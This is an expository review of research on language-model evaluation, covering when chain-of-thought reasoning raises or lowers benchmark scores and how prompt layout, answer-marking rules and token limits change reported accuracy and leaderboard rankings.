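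In one experiment, models were given 15 strings of letters generated by a hidden set of rules and had to decide whether a new string followed the same rules. People can often learn to recognise such strings without being able to state the rules. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 87.5% when it answered directly to 64.4% when it reasoned first; guessing would give 50%. Of seven other models tested both ways, six lost between 2 and 9 percentage points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no significant change.

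The result that drew the most attention was that OpenAI's o1-preview scored 57.7% on a subset of 440 strings, 36.3 points below the 94.0% that GPT-4o scored when answering directly. The gap cannot be attributed to reasoning alone, because these are two different models. GPT-4o's own drop of 23.1 points when asked to reason first is better evidence that reasoning lowered scores.

The second task was to pick out a person's face from five similar ones. Small differences between faces are hard to put into words. All six models tested did worse with reasoning, though the drop was not significant for one. GPT-4o fell from 64.0% to 51.2%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell only from 97.8% to 94.8%.

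The remaining task shows most clearly how reasoning can mislead a model. GPT-4o had to learn labels for ten vehicles by going through the list repeatedly and receiving the correct label after each guess. One feature predicted the label 80% of the time, while each vehicle's unique colour always predicted it correctly. GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 passes to get the whole list right when it answered directly, and 12.5 when it reasoned first. When reasoning, it tended to stall at about eight correct labels out of ten, which is what the 80% rule would give. Reasoning seems to have led the model to look for a general rule, even though the correct labels were all in the prompt and it could have looked them up.

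Reasoning had mixed effects on the three tasks where Liu and colleagues did not expect it to hurt performance. It raised GPT-4o's accuracy at spotting contradictions from 53.2% to 93.9% on one dataset, but lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 73.2% to 68.2%. It helped the Claude models choose the best of four apartments from long descriptions, while Llama 3.1 70B often failed to give any answer after reasoning. The first version of the paper reported no negative effects on these tasks, but the version published in 2025 more accurately describes the effects as mixed.

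Liu and colleagues chose tasks where they expected reasoning to do harm, so their results do not show how often it does so in ordinary use, though they do suggest which kinds of task to check. Failures were significantly more common, and larger, in their 50 results than in 378 earlier comparisons from a pooled analysis.

Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that asking a model to reason before answering can lower its accuracy on a task that resembles logic. They tested 28 models on yes-or-no questions about what can be inferred from generics, which are statements such as "Birds fly" that allow for exceptions. If Tweety is a bird, it is reasonable to infer that Tweety flies, unless one also learns that Tweety is a penguin. Among the 18 models that scored above 75% with direct answers, reasoning first lowered accuracy by an average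 of 11.1 points.

Results varied widely around that average. Yi 34B and two versions of Llama 2, all older models, lost between 33 and 42 points each. Without them, the average loss is about 5.6 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score hardly changed, and one version of GPT-4o gained 17.4 points. Selecting models with high direct scores also makes a loss more likely, because their scores have more room to fall than to rise. Across all 28 models the average loss was 3.9 points, though much of the difference from the selected group's average comes from two Code Llama models whose direct scores were far below chance.

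Kirkpatrick and Sterken read a sample of the wrong answers and found that models often treated "Birds fly" as "All birds fly", or rejected a reasonable inference because it was not strictly valid. Others relied too heavily on statistics, or reached a conclusion that contradicted their own steps. The instruction to reason may have pushed the models towards the strict deduction common in logic exercises. Kirkpatrick and Sterken also suspect that some models answer "yes" by default, which could explain some of the high scores for direct answers, because "yes" is correct for most of the patterns tested. Such a model's score would fall once it began to consider each case, without any loss of ability.

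### Thinking modes, effort levels and token budgets

Most of the models in these experiments reasoned only if the prompt led them to. With current reasoning models, the evaluator usually controls reasoning through a setting. Some models have a switch that turns thinking on or off. Others have effort levels, such as low, medium and high, and tend to reason longer at higher levels. A token budget limits how much the model can reason before it has to answer.

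Accuracy often rises with the length of the reasoning and then falls, according to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026). One explanation is that errors accumulate. If each step has a 1% chance of going wrong and the model never corrects a mistake, a chain of 10 steps is free of errors 90% of the time and a chain of 100 steps only 37% of the time. But dividing a problem into more steps also makes each step easier, so accuracy is highest at an intermediate length. Research summarised in *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) indicates that this best length is shorter for more capable models, and that DeepSeek-R1 has one too.

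Much of the evidence against long reasoning is correlational. *The Deterministic Horizon* cites a finding that incorrect answers to difficult problems contained 225% more tokens than correct ones. Hard questions lead to both long reasoning and wrong answers, so this does not show that the length caused the errors. A test that varies the limit on reasoning while keeping the model and questions the same is more informative. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports one, using questions about what other people believe or intend. Limiting thinking tokens reduced the failures that came with long deliberation, and moderate reasoning gave the best results. The models also tended to start from the answer options and look for a justification. Making them reason first and then match their conclusion to the options helped.

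The effect of extended thinking also varies within a single benchmark. On *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, it helped with questions about social intent, where the literal reading is misleading. It hurt on some trick questions about wording and everyday physics, where the model sometimes reasoned its way from a correct immediate answer to a wrong one. Liu and colleagues found something similar in older models.

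Thinking can also interfere with the use of tools. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes cases in which a system succeeded with thinking off and failed with it on. In one, the model made an error when it worked out a calculation in its reasoning, but got the right answer with thinking off by running a program. In another, it concluded that an online document was unavailable and never searched for it. These are selected failures and do not show that thinking lowers the system's overall score.

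All of this makes "zero-shot" a much less informative label than it was in 2020. When GPT-3 was the leading model, a zero-shot score was nearly always a score for direct answers. The same label now covers very different tests:

| Zero-shot test | Reasoning before the answer |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 on MMLU, 2020 | None, because the evaluator compared the probabilities of the answer letters |
| Kojima and colleagues, CoT condition, 2022 | Yes, prompted by one sentence |
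| Meincke and colleagues, default condition, 2025 | Often, though the prompt did not ask for it |
| A current reasoning model at high effort | Yes, usually at length |

Comparing the first and last rows would mix the effect of reasoning with years of progress in the models. To separate them, an evaluator can run one model on the same questions at each setting and report the number of tokens it used along with the scores. The token counts matter because a model may not follow the setting or instruction. According to *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, some models keep reasoning even when told to answer directly. If a model does this in the "direct" condition, its scores in the direct and reasoning conditions may be almost equal even though reasoning contributes a great deal to both.

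## Pooled results on chain of thought across many papers and models

A single experiment on chain of thought covers a few models and tasks, and its result may depend on one prompt or scoring program. Chain of thought tripled PaLM's score on GSM8K and made several models worse at recognising faces, but neither result shows the typical effect. Pooling many comparisons gives a better idea of that effect and how it varies by task, because the quirks of individual experiments tend to cancel out, although errors shared by most of the experiments remain.

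### Results from 110 papers

In *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) collected results from three 2024 conferences, one on machine learning and two on language processing. They started with 4,642 papers, kept the 516 that mentioned chain of thought at least twice, and read those for comparisons with direct answers on the same model and dataset. That left 110 papers, with 1,218 comparisons on 264 datasets. They excluded majority voting, external tools, models that take images as input and models fine-tuned to reason. If a paper included several prompts, they used the best one for chain of thought and the best one for direct answers.

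They sorted the tasks into 14 categories based on their descriptions, without looking at the results. Reasoning raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (ones a computer program could solve, such as sorting words), 12.3 points in mathematics and 6.9 points in logic. Across these three categories, the average score was 56.9 with reasoning and 45.5 without. On all other tasks, it was 56.8 with reasoning and 56.1 without.

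A few of the other tasks did gain a lot. Sprague and colleagues argue that many of them contain hidden symbolic work. For example, the navigation task in BIG-Bench Hard requires the model to count steps, and the Moral Scenarios questions in MMLU require it to combine two judgements. This is plausible, but explanations found after seeing the results are weaker evidence than categories fixed in advance. Some exceptions, such as a dataset for judging the quality of dialogue, have no such explanation.

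### Fourteen models on twenty datasets

The same researchers ran their own tests on 14 instruction-tuned models, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table shows average zero-shot accuracy, in per cent.

| Category | Examples | Direct | CoT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | GSM8K, MATH | 22.6 | 50.2 | 27.6 |
| Symbolic | BIG-Bench Hard, formal logic | 45.2 | 56.1 | 10.9 |
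| Knowledge | MMLU, school science | 73.3 | 77.5 | 4.2 |
| Soft reasoning | Murder mysteries, law school admission tests | 58.3 | 60.3 | 2.0 |
| Commonsense | CommonsenseQA, StrategyQA | 74.8 | 75.7 | 0.9 |

The average gain for mathematics is probably too low because it includes GPQA. Every model scored between 18% and 28% on GPQA under both prompts, and guessing gives 25%. Sprague and colleagues may have posed or marked these questions incorrectly, since reasoning clearly helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the harder GPQA Diamond in Meincke and colleagues' tests. Without GPQA, the average gain in mathematics is about 37 points.

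The average gain on soft reasoning was small, but the strongest models gained more. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each gained 8.1 points, while Qwen 2 7B lost 5.0. More than half of GPT-4o's gain came from MuSR, a set of long stories that test multi-step inference. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 70.8% to 87.6% on identifying a murderer, and from 45.3% to 67.6% on working out where a character would look for an object.

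An earlier and much smaller comparison found a similar pattern. *A comparison of chain-of-thought reasoning strategies across datasets and models* (Hebenstreit et al., 2024) tested six models from early 2023 on 198 multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and everyday knowledge, with no mathematics dataset. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, GPT-4 scored 0.71 without a reasoning prompt and 0.83 with the best of nine, whereas the average over all six models rose only from 0.49 to 0.54. Picking the best of nine prompts on so few questions exaggerates the gain, but the other eight also raised GPT-4's score.

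Sprague and colleagues also tested whether the gains on knowledge, soft reasoning and commonsense tasks were statistically significant. Of the 182 combinations of model and dataset, 59 showed a significant gain, and 26 of these were on MMLU or MMLU-Pro. They set a strict threshold (p below 0.00027) because they ran so many tests. Some of the other combinations may therefore have had real gains that were too small to detect.

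Few-shot prompts mostly left the pattern unchanged, except on a MuSR task about assigning people to jobs. On that task, reasoning lowered Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy by 1.6 points with no example but raised it by 25.6 points with one. The researchers suggest that the example made a complicated final step clearer.

### Equations in MMLU

MMLU mixes calculation with factual recall, so Sprague and colleagues split its questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's output. They report that questions with an equals sign in either place accounted for up to 95% of the gain from chain of thought.

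The share of the gain that came from questions with an equals sign varied widely between models. It was 100% for Qwen 2 7B and 94% for Llama 3.1 70B, but their total gains were only 2.5 and 1.9 points. The share was 58% for GPT-4o and 10% for Llama 2 7B, and the median for the 14 models was about 62%. This is a strong concentration, since only about a tenth of the questions had an equals sign. Of GPT-4o's total gain of 4.2 points, 2.4 came from these questions and 1.8 from the rest. Dividing by the size of each group gives a gain of about 23 points on questions with an equals sign and 2 points on those without. On MMLU-Pro, where about 40% of questions had an equals sign, the median share of the gain was 89%.

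A question belongs to the equals-sign group if the model writes an equation while reasoning, so the grouping depends partly on how the model solved it. An evaluator therefore cannot sort all new questions this way before running the model.

### Planning a solution and carrying it out

Reasoning could help a model with mathematics and logic problems by helping it work out what to calculate or by helping it do the calculation. To separate these effects, Sprague and colleagues had models first write a formal plan, which was a Python program for arithmetic and a set of logical formulas for logic problems. For example, if someone's count of 48 people at a party is 20% too high, the plan might be to compute 48 / 1.2. The model then either stated the result at once or worked through the plan in steps. In another condition, an external program (a Python interpreter or a theorem prover) ran the plan.

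These are the accuracies of GPT-4o mini, in per cent. GSM8K-Hard is GSM8K with larger numbers, and ContextHub and FOLIO are logic datasets.

| Method | GSM8K | GSM8K-Hard | ContextHub, deduction | ContextHub, abduction | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 32.8 | 12.3 | 44.3 | 59.2 | 64.0 |
| Plan, then direct answer | 39.3 | 17.4 | 56.2 | 61.7 | 63.5 |
| Ordinary CoT | 94.2 | 52.2 | 59.2 | 76.9 | 70.4 |
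| Plan, then CoT | 92.0 | 51.5 | 63.2 | 74.2 | 70.4 |
| Plan, then external program | 90.5 | 70.4 | 90.7 | 74.7 | 62.6 |

On GSM8K, a plan alone added 6.5 points, while ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning added 61.4. The plans must have been good, because 90.5% of answers were correct when Python executed the plans. The model's main difficulty was therefore in carrying out the steps without writing them down. The theory that written reasoning provides extra computation predicts this. The comparison is not exact, because the plans for Python came from a different prompt.

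Sprague and colleagues conclude that chain of thought is a poor substitute for an external solver. Their results for four models support this only in part. A solver helps when the model can translate the problem reliably and the calculation is hard. The solver beat chain of thought in 12 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, including all four on GSM8K-Hard, where the arithmetic is laborious. On ordinary GSM8K, it won only for the weakest model, Mistral 7B. It never won on FOLIO, largely because the models often wrote formulas that the theorem prover could not run. This happened with 25% of GPT-4o mini's plans and 47% of Mistral 7B's, and the researchers replaced these answers with random guesses.

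### Possible biases in the pooled result

Published papers are a selective sample. Researchers who propose a reasoning method have a motive to report the tasks on which it works. They may also try more reasoning prompts than direct ones, which favors reasoning when the analysis keeps the best of each. Both biases would make reasoning look better than it is, so they cannot explain why it improved scores so little outside mathematics, symbolic tasks and logic. The tests run for the analysis itself, which did not depend on publication, showed much the same pattern.

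Reasoning also has an advantage because it uses more computation, since a model that reasons writes far more tokens. Sprague and colleagues suggest making the comparison fairer by giving the direct method a similar amount of computation, for instance by combining its answers to several prompts. This might erase the 0.7-point average gain on other tasks, but it is unlikely to close a 50-point gap on GSM8K.

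Other problems could make reasoning outside mathematics look less useful than it is. Some of the easier benchmarks left little room for improvement. Without reasoning, GPT-4o correctly answered 98.1% of the questions in ARC Easy, a school science test. Models may also have memorised answers to old benchmarks, which would raise their scores when they answer directly.

Differences in answer format also complicate the comparison. Twelve of the 20 datasets are multiple-choice, so a model that answers directly gets some questions right by guessing. Three of the four short-answer datasets are mathematical, so any comparison between mathematics and other subjects is partly a comparison between formats. The fourth, MuSiQue, requires linking several facts, and reasoning did not help on it overall. The MMLU results are better evidence that the subject matters, because all its questions have the same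 format and the gain was still concentrated in those with equations.

The most important limit of these results is the age and type of the models. None of the 14 was a reasoning model, and the survey of papers excluded models fine-tuned to reason. The results therefore measure what a prompt adds to an instruction-tuned model from 2023 or 2024, but not how much a model gains from being trained to reason.

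### Later tests of many models

More recent results on ordinary models mostly agree with the pooled ones. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) reports average gains across three models of about 60 points on GSM8K and MATH, 3.2 on MMLU and 1.4 on the harder version of ARC. Programming fits the pattern less well. Writing code is clearly a symbolic task, but on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, reasoning changed the three models' scores by −28.7, +9.1 and +23.2 points.

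*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) offers further support, though it mainly studied how 34 models respond to reworded questions. It used six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, none of which was a dedicated mathematics test. In a side experiment, models produced five chains of reasoning per question, and a majority vote decided the answer. Only some models could do this reliably, and even these typically gained less than 3% over direct answers, despite having five attempts. Three weaker models gained more, but none exceeded 70% accuracy.

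Reasoning also made the models about 7% less consistent in their answers to different wordings of the same question. Some of that loss may be due to random sampling, since only the direct answers always used the most probable token. Lunardi and colleagues do not give full results for this experiment, so it is modest evidence.

One large set of results seems to contradict Sprague and colleagues on mathematics. Khan, Nguyen and colleagues tested 20 models on seven benchmarks in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (October 2026). Adding "Let's think step by step" raised average accuracy on GSM8K by only about one point, from 77.4% to 78.5%. The table compares GSM8K scores, in per cent, for three models that both groups tested. The first two columns of scores come from Sprague and colleagues and the last two from Khan and colleagues.

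| Model | Told to answer at once | Told to reason | No instruction | "Let's think step by step" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.8 | 95.8 | 88.6 | 89.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 31.8 | 94.1 | 88.5 | 88.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.5 | 85.4 | 79.9 | 80.4 |

The two groups used different baselines. Khan and colleagues' zero-shot prompt, like Meincke and colleagues' default condition, left the models free to reason, and they evidently did. The result therefore shows only that instructing the models to reason adds little, and the reasoning itself may still help.

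Models may reason even when told to answer directly, which can hide some of the gain from chain of thought. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, told 29 open-weight models to show no working, but the models still answered at length a third of the time. For the most accurate of the 36 models they studied, reasoning added 2.7 points when the baseline was a request for a direct answer, and 16.0 points when they forced the model to answer directly. Changing the baseline also reversed which model gained more in about one in five pairs of models. Sprague and colleagues had guarded against this problem by checking where the answer appeared in the output, and in the direct condition it nearly always began within the first 60 characters.

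Khan and colleagues mainly studied the effect of adding a role to the prompt, such as "You are an expert mathematician". On GSM8K, adding a role raised the average score by about one more point, even though they reported only the best role and wording for each model. The largest gain was 44 points, for Gemma 3 12B on a five-option algebra test. The model had scored 23% without the role, close to guessing, so the role may have fixed a problem with the format of its answers. Another model scored 3.9% on the same test when told to act as a poet. That is far below chance, which also suggests that the marking program often failed to find a valid answer.

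On OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, the instruction to think step by step lowered the scores of 13 of the 20 models. This fits the conclusion of Sprague and colleagues that reasoning helps little outside mathematics and logic, but some of the changes are suspiciously large. Gemma 3 12B, for example, fell from 85% to 33%. The marking program could take the first capital letter from A to E as the answer, so it may have marked letters in the reasoning instead of the final answers.

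Legal analysis is different because it requires written reasoning in any case. *Benchmarking Multi-Step Legal Reasoning* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on descriptions of Chinese insider-trading cases. Its standard prompt already asked for a complete chain of reasoning. The "chain-of-thought" prompt added a fixed sequence of six steps designed by legal experts, from the formation of the inside information to the penalty. The experiment therefore compares two ways of reasoning and cannot test the claim that reasoning adds little outside mathematics and logic.

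The main score was the share of the experts' points that the model also made. The prescribed steps raised it by an average of 2.7 percentage points for eight general models and 2.4 for four models fine-tuned on legal texts, but lowered it by 2.2 for seven reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 65.8% to 58.6% and QwQ-32B from 65.7% to 55.5%, though o3-mini gained 3.8 percentage points. Legal experts who read the outputs found that the prescribed steps led reasoning models to misapply the law and invent parts of the analysis. Models did better when the prompt told them to devise their own steps. The drop for these reasoning models came from prescribing how they reason, so it doesn't show whether they should reason at all.

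## Tests of prompt format and marking rules

Marking faults have already explained some odd results, such as a parser that missed most labels in the news-classification study and a GSM8K rule that took the last number instead of the boxed one. Other researchers have studied the problem directly by keeping the model and questions the same and changing only the prompt's layout or the rule for marking answers.

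### Separators, spaces and capitals

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varied details that should not affect a prompt's meaning. Across 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, they changed the punctuation after labels such as "Passage", the spacing between fields, the capitalization, and the numbering of options (A, 1 or I). They kept the exemplars and their order the same. In most tests they compared the probabilities the model gave to the valid answers, so it could not lose marks by writing something unreadable.

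With ten random formats per task, the median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. On a task with four possible labels, replacing the colons after "passage" and "answer" with spaces raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Guessing would give about 25%, so the colons had probably made the model favour a label that was seldom right. Under a different marking rule, which checked whether the output began with the correct answer, the version with colons did better on this task, scoring 61.2% against 33.2%.

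Larger models and extra exemplars did not remove the effect. Across 320 formats, LLaMA-2-70B had a median gap of 17.1 points with one exemplar. (Testing more formats widens the gap, so this figure is not comparable with the 7.5 points from ten formats.) A quarter of tasks had a gap of at least 29 points with one exemplar and at least 31 with five. GPT-3.5 was less sensitive, with a median gap of 6.4 points, but its largest gap was 56 points.

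The gap between the best and worst formats overstates how much an ordinary choice of format changes a score. Across 500 formats, the median standard deviation was about 4 points, which is still enough to change the result of a close comparison. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points under one format, the other led by at least two points under a second format 14% of the time. No format suited every model, either. A format that beat another on LLaMA-2-7B also beat it on LLaMA-2-13B only 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

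Part of the sensitivity came from marking. When Sclar and colleagues required the output to begin with the correct answer, the median gap rose to between 12 and 28 points, depending on the model. Formats with low accuracy also tended to produce fewer valid answers. But gaps remained when the researchers compared probabilities, and unreadable answers cannot explain those. One likely cause is that spacing changes how a prompt divides into tokens. In *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model scored from 0% to 34% on HumanEval, depending on which of nine neutral endings followed the prompt.

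### Three programs for one benchmark

In 2023, users of Hugging Face's leaderboard for open models noticed that LLaMA 65B scored much lower on MMLU there than in its developers' paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes how the company ran eight models through three programs: the original MMLU code, Stanford's HELM, and the version of lm-eval behind the leaderboard. All three programs used five exemplars. The table shows the scores of three of the models, in per cent.

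| Program | How it read the answer | LLaMA 65B | Falcon 40B | GPT-NeoX 20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Took the most probable of the four letters | 63.6 | 55.8 | 26.2 |
| HELM | Had the model write its answer and checked for the correct letter | 63.7 | 57.1 | 25.6 |
| lm-eval, early 2023 | Took the most probable full answer, letter and text together | 48.8 | 52.7 | 33.3 |

LLaMA 65B led Falcon 40B by about seven points under two programs and trailed it by four under the third. HELM's marking rule is stricter than the original one. If a model's most probable next word is "Zygote", HELM gives no mark, while the original code considers only the four answer letters. The stricter rule made almost no difference to LLaMA 65B's score, probably because the exemplars already led it to answer with a letter.

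The audit does not isolate the effect of scoring full answers, because the prompts also differed slightly. The lm-eval prompt left out the line naming the subject and added the word "Choices". The lm-eval maintainers later changed the program to match the original. In 2024, Stanford CRFM set up a separate leaderboard, *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, with standard prompts and every prompt and prediction open to inspection.

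The same kind of mismatch can affect newer models. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested Qwen3-14B on 1,000 MMLU questions. Three setups gave scores between 75.2% and 77.2%, and a fourth gave 21.1%. The fourth wrapped the question in the model's chat template (the markup that separates the user's turn from the model's) and compared the probabilities of the answer letters at the start of the reply, where the model did not reliably put its answer. A similar comparison showed a gap of 12.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.6 for Mistral 7B, so evaluators cannot correct for the problem by adding a fixed number of points.

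### Option letters or full answer texts

In *OLMES*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) propose a standard for testing base models that specifies, among other details, whether to score option letters or full answer texts (the cloze format). They compared the two formats on 15 models and ten benchmarks.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the eight weakest models scored close to chance when answering by letter but above chance when using the full answer texts. Strong models did better with letters. Llama 3 70B, for example, scored 93.7% with letters and 69.0% with full texts. Models learn to answer by letter during training. OLMo, a 7-billion-parameter model, did not begin to answer MMLU questions by letter until it had trained on about 400 billion tokens, although its score with full texts was already above chance.

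OLMES requires running both versions and keeping the better score. This avoids mistaking a weak model's inability to use answer letters for a lack of knowledge, or lowering a strong model's score with an unnatural layout. Taking the higher score favours every model slightly, since chance sometimes decides which is higher, but the bias is small when the two are far apart. The standard also fixes the method of correcting for answer length and five exemplars per benchmark, chosen by hand to cover the answer letters evenly.

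Without such a rule, published scores can be misleading. On one leaderboard, which scored the full text of each answer option, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B got almost the same result on ARC-Challenge, at 59.4% and 60.2%. The developer scored answer letters instead and reported 67.6% and 78.6%. Both sources used 25 exemplars, so the label "25-shot" would not have revealed the difference in method. OLMES does not cover chain-of-thought prompts.

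### Repeated trials and the threshold for "correct"

The Wharton group's first report on prompting, from March 2025, asked how often a model must be right before a question counts as correct. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 1*, gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond 100 times under each of four prompts. The standard prompt told the model to write "The correct answer is" followed by its choice. With this prompt, GPT-4o's results depended heavily on the threshold:

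| Correct answers required in 100 trials | Share of questions passed | Lead over a 25% guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30.1% | 5.1 points, not significant |
| 90 | 36.1% | 11.1 points |
| 51 | 46.7% | 21.7 points |

Meincke and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o was not significantly better than guessing at the strictest threshold, which requires a model to answer a question correctly all 100 times. Their 25% baseline fits only a guesser who repeats the same guess, because someone who guessed afresh each time would almost never be right 100 times in a row. The comparison is still reasonable, because the researchers set the models to choose the most probable token at each step, and a model without the relevant knowledge would tend to repeat the same answer.

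Removing the format instruction lowered GPT-4o's score by 8.6 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 12.1 at the strictest threshold, but made no significant difference to either model at the 51% threshold. The instruction made answers more consistent without changing what the models usually answered. Unreadable answers could explain part of the drop. If 1% were unreadable at random, a question that the model always got right would have only a 37% chance of passing all 100 trials.

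The other two prompts replaced the opening words with "Please answer" or "I order you to answer". For GPT-4o, neither was significantly better over the whole benchmark at any threshold. On individual questions, however, accuracy differed by as much as 61 points in favour of "please" and 63 points in favour of the order. These were the largest gaps among 198 questions, but they are too large to be chance over 100 trials.

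### Correct answers that the program cannot read

The clearest way to test marking rules is to apply several to the same answers. Verma saved one set of Qwen3-8B's answers to GSM8K and marked it three ways. Taking the last number gave a score of 90.4%, taking the number after a special marker gave 87.9%, and looking for phrases such as "answer is" or a closing equation gave 54.6%. The third rule often picked up a number from the middle of the working.

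Limiting answer length can have an even larger effect. The same model scored 51.6% on GSM8K with a limit of 256 tokens and 93.2% with a limit of 1,024, because the lower limit cut off 59% of its answers. A limit high enough for direct answers can therefore make chain of thought appear harmful.

Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, measured how much of the effect of layout comes from unreadable answers. He tested four models on questions from seven benchmarks in five layouts, including one that asked for the answer in JSON, a structured data format. The average gap between a model's best and worst layout was 76 points for Phi-4 but only 2.4 for Qwen2.5 72B. Under the JSON layout, the marking program could read just 2.8% of Phi-4's answers, and the model's accuracy was 0.7%. After adjusting for differences between models, benchmarks and layouts, a 10-point rise in the share of readable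 answers went with a rise of about 8 points in accuracy. However, Mehta capped answers at 24 tokens, which leaves little room for a JSON wrapper and almost none for reasoning, so the gaps may be wider than in a normal test.

### The argument that sensitivity is mostly an artefact

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that rigid marking accounts for much of the prompt sensitivity reported in earlier studies. They tested seven instruction-tuned models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. They marked the answers both by conventional rules and with another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was given the question and judged whether the response matched the reference answer.

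On ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2 9B scored between 25% and 90% depending on the template when its answers were chosen by comparing option probabilities. The standard deviation across templates was 28 points, and it fell to 0.5 when the judge marked written answers instead. Model rankings were also more consistent with the judge, as the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92 among the four open-weight models. The standard deviation fell for older models too, from 14.1 points to 1.8 for Llama 2 7B Chat, so the improvement is not simply due to newer models being more robust.

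A language model judge is not always necessary. On MATH, conventional marking included a program that recognises equivalent expressions, and the rankings from conventional marking were as stable as the judge's, with correlations of 0.96 for both.

The multiple-choice experiments changed whether the models wrote an answer as well as how they were marked. Under the conventional rule the models wrote nothing, while the judge read their written answers. Several templates also told the model to begin with words such as "I have chosen option", so a letter was not the natural next token. The conventional scores may therefore reflect the kind of mismatch that Verma found. This supports the claim that the measurement was at fault, but it does not show that the judge recognised correct answers that a parser had missed.

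The averages also understate the remaining sensitivity. On GPQA Diamond, the correlation for the four open-weight models rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. Hua and colleagues' figure of 0.90 for the judge includes three stronger commercial models, which are easy to rank above the others. Human markers checked one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. They agreed closely with the judge overall, but on GPQA Diamond only 52% of questions received the same verdict under every template. Changes in individual answers can cancel out in the average, as they did with GPT-4o's responses to "please" and "I order you".

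*Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM* (2026) agrees that rigid extraction can inflate apparent sensitivity, but cites newer evidence that word choice alone affects output quality. Judge models can also be sensitive to prompts. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini preferred the same response under two equivalent judging prompts on only eight of ten questions. That is a tiny sample, and choosing the better of two responses is harder than checking an answer against a reference. Hua and colleagues got nearly identical scores on ARC-Challenge when they used GPT-4o-mini as the judge instead of Gemini.

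Evaluators also disagree about whether to count an answer as wrong when the marking program can't extract it. In *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), the program failed to extract an answer from 98% of one small Gemma model's Korean responses and 13% of its English ones. The researchers counted these as errors because the instructions required a boxed answer. Marking them this way fairly tests whether the model follows instructions, but it is a poor measure of what the model knows.

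### A worked case

Suppose a model gets 90% of questions right, but the marking program cannot read 20% of its answers, and right and wrong answers are equally likely to be unreadable. If a is the model's accuracy and u is the unreadable share, then

score = a × (1 − u) = 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72

If a model answers 900 of 1,000 test questions correctly but the marking program cannot read 180 of those answers, the model scores 72%. If adding an exemplar that shows the required format makes every answer readable, the score rises to 90%. The model still gets the same questions right, but the 18-point gain could be mistaken for greater ability. The exemplar can also change rankings. A second model that gets 80% right and always uses the required format would lead the first by 8 points without the exemplar and trail it by 10 with it.

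Reporting the share of unreadable answers makes this easier to detect. *Script Fragmentation and Format* (2025) reports it as a "response error rate", the proportion of responses that do not begin with any valid answer. Dividing the score by the readable share gives 0.72 / 0.80 = 0.90, the model's true accuracy, but only because right and wrong answers were equally likely to be unreadable. If the 200 unreadable answers included all 100 wrong ones, the score would be 80% and the same division would give 100%. If all 200 were right, the score would be 70% and the division would give 87.5%. An evaluator would have to read the 200 answers to find out which case applies.

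## Leaderboards run again with different prompts

If a new prompt raised every model's score by five points, their ranking would stay the same. Anyone choosing between models therefore needs to know whether prompts help some models more than others. Several groups have tested this by running the same benchmarks under different prompts and comparing the rankings.

### Reworded instructions

In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) tested 16 instruction-tuned open models with 80 million to 15 billion parameters. They ran all 16 on ten tasks from LMentry, a set of simple language exercises such as writing a word without a given letter. They also ran the 11 largest on 15 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to reword each task's instruction many times, then removed faulty versions, which left about 175 to 240 per task.

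They compared rankings with Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of models. If P pairs are in the same order in both rankings and Q pairs are in the opposite order, then without ties

tau = (P − Q) / (P + Q)

Identical rankings give a tau of 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings average 0. Five models make ten pairs. If a new prompt swaps the top two models and leaves the others alone, nine pairs keep their order and one reverses, so tau is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Swapping the first and last models reverses seven pairs and gives −0.4. Tau doesn't measure the gaps between scores, so a swap between models 0.1 points apart counts as much as one between models 20 points apart.

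On 15 of the 25 tasks, at least two wordings produced rankings with a negative tau. On one BIG-Bench Hard task, the model T0pp came first under one wording and ninth under another. These are extreme cases, drawn from the more than 15,000 pairs that 175 wordings make. Kendall's W is a fairer summary because it measures agreement across all the wordings, on a scale from 0 to 1. With this many wordings, it nearly equals the average rank correlation between pairs of wordings. W was between 0.63 and 0.87 on the BIG-Bench Hard tasks but only 0.27 to 0.54 on LMentry.

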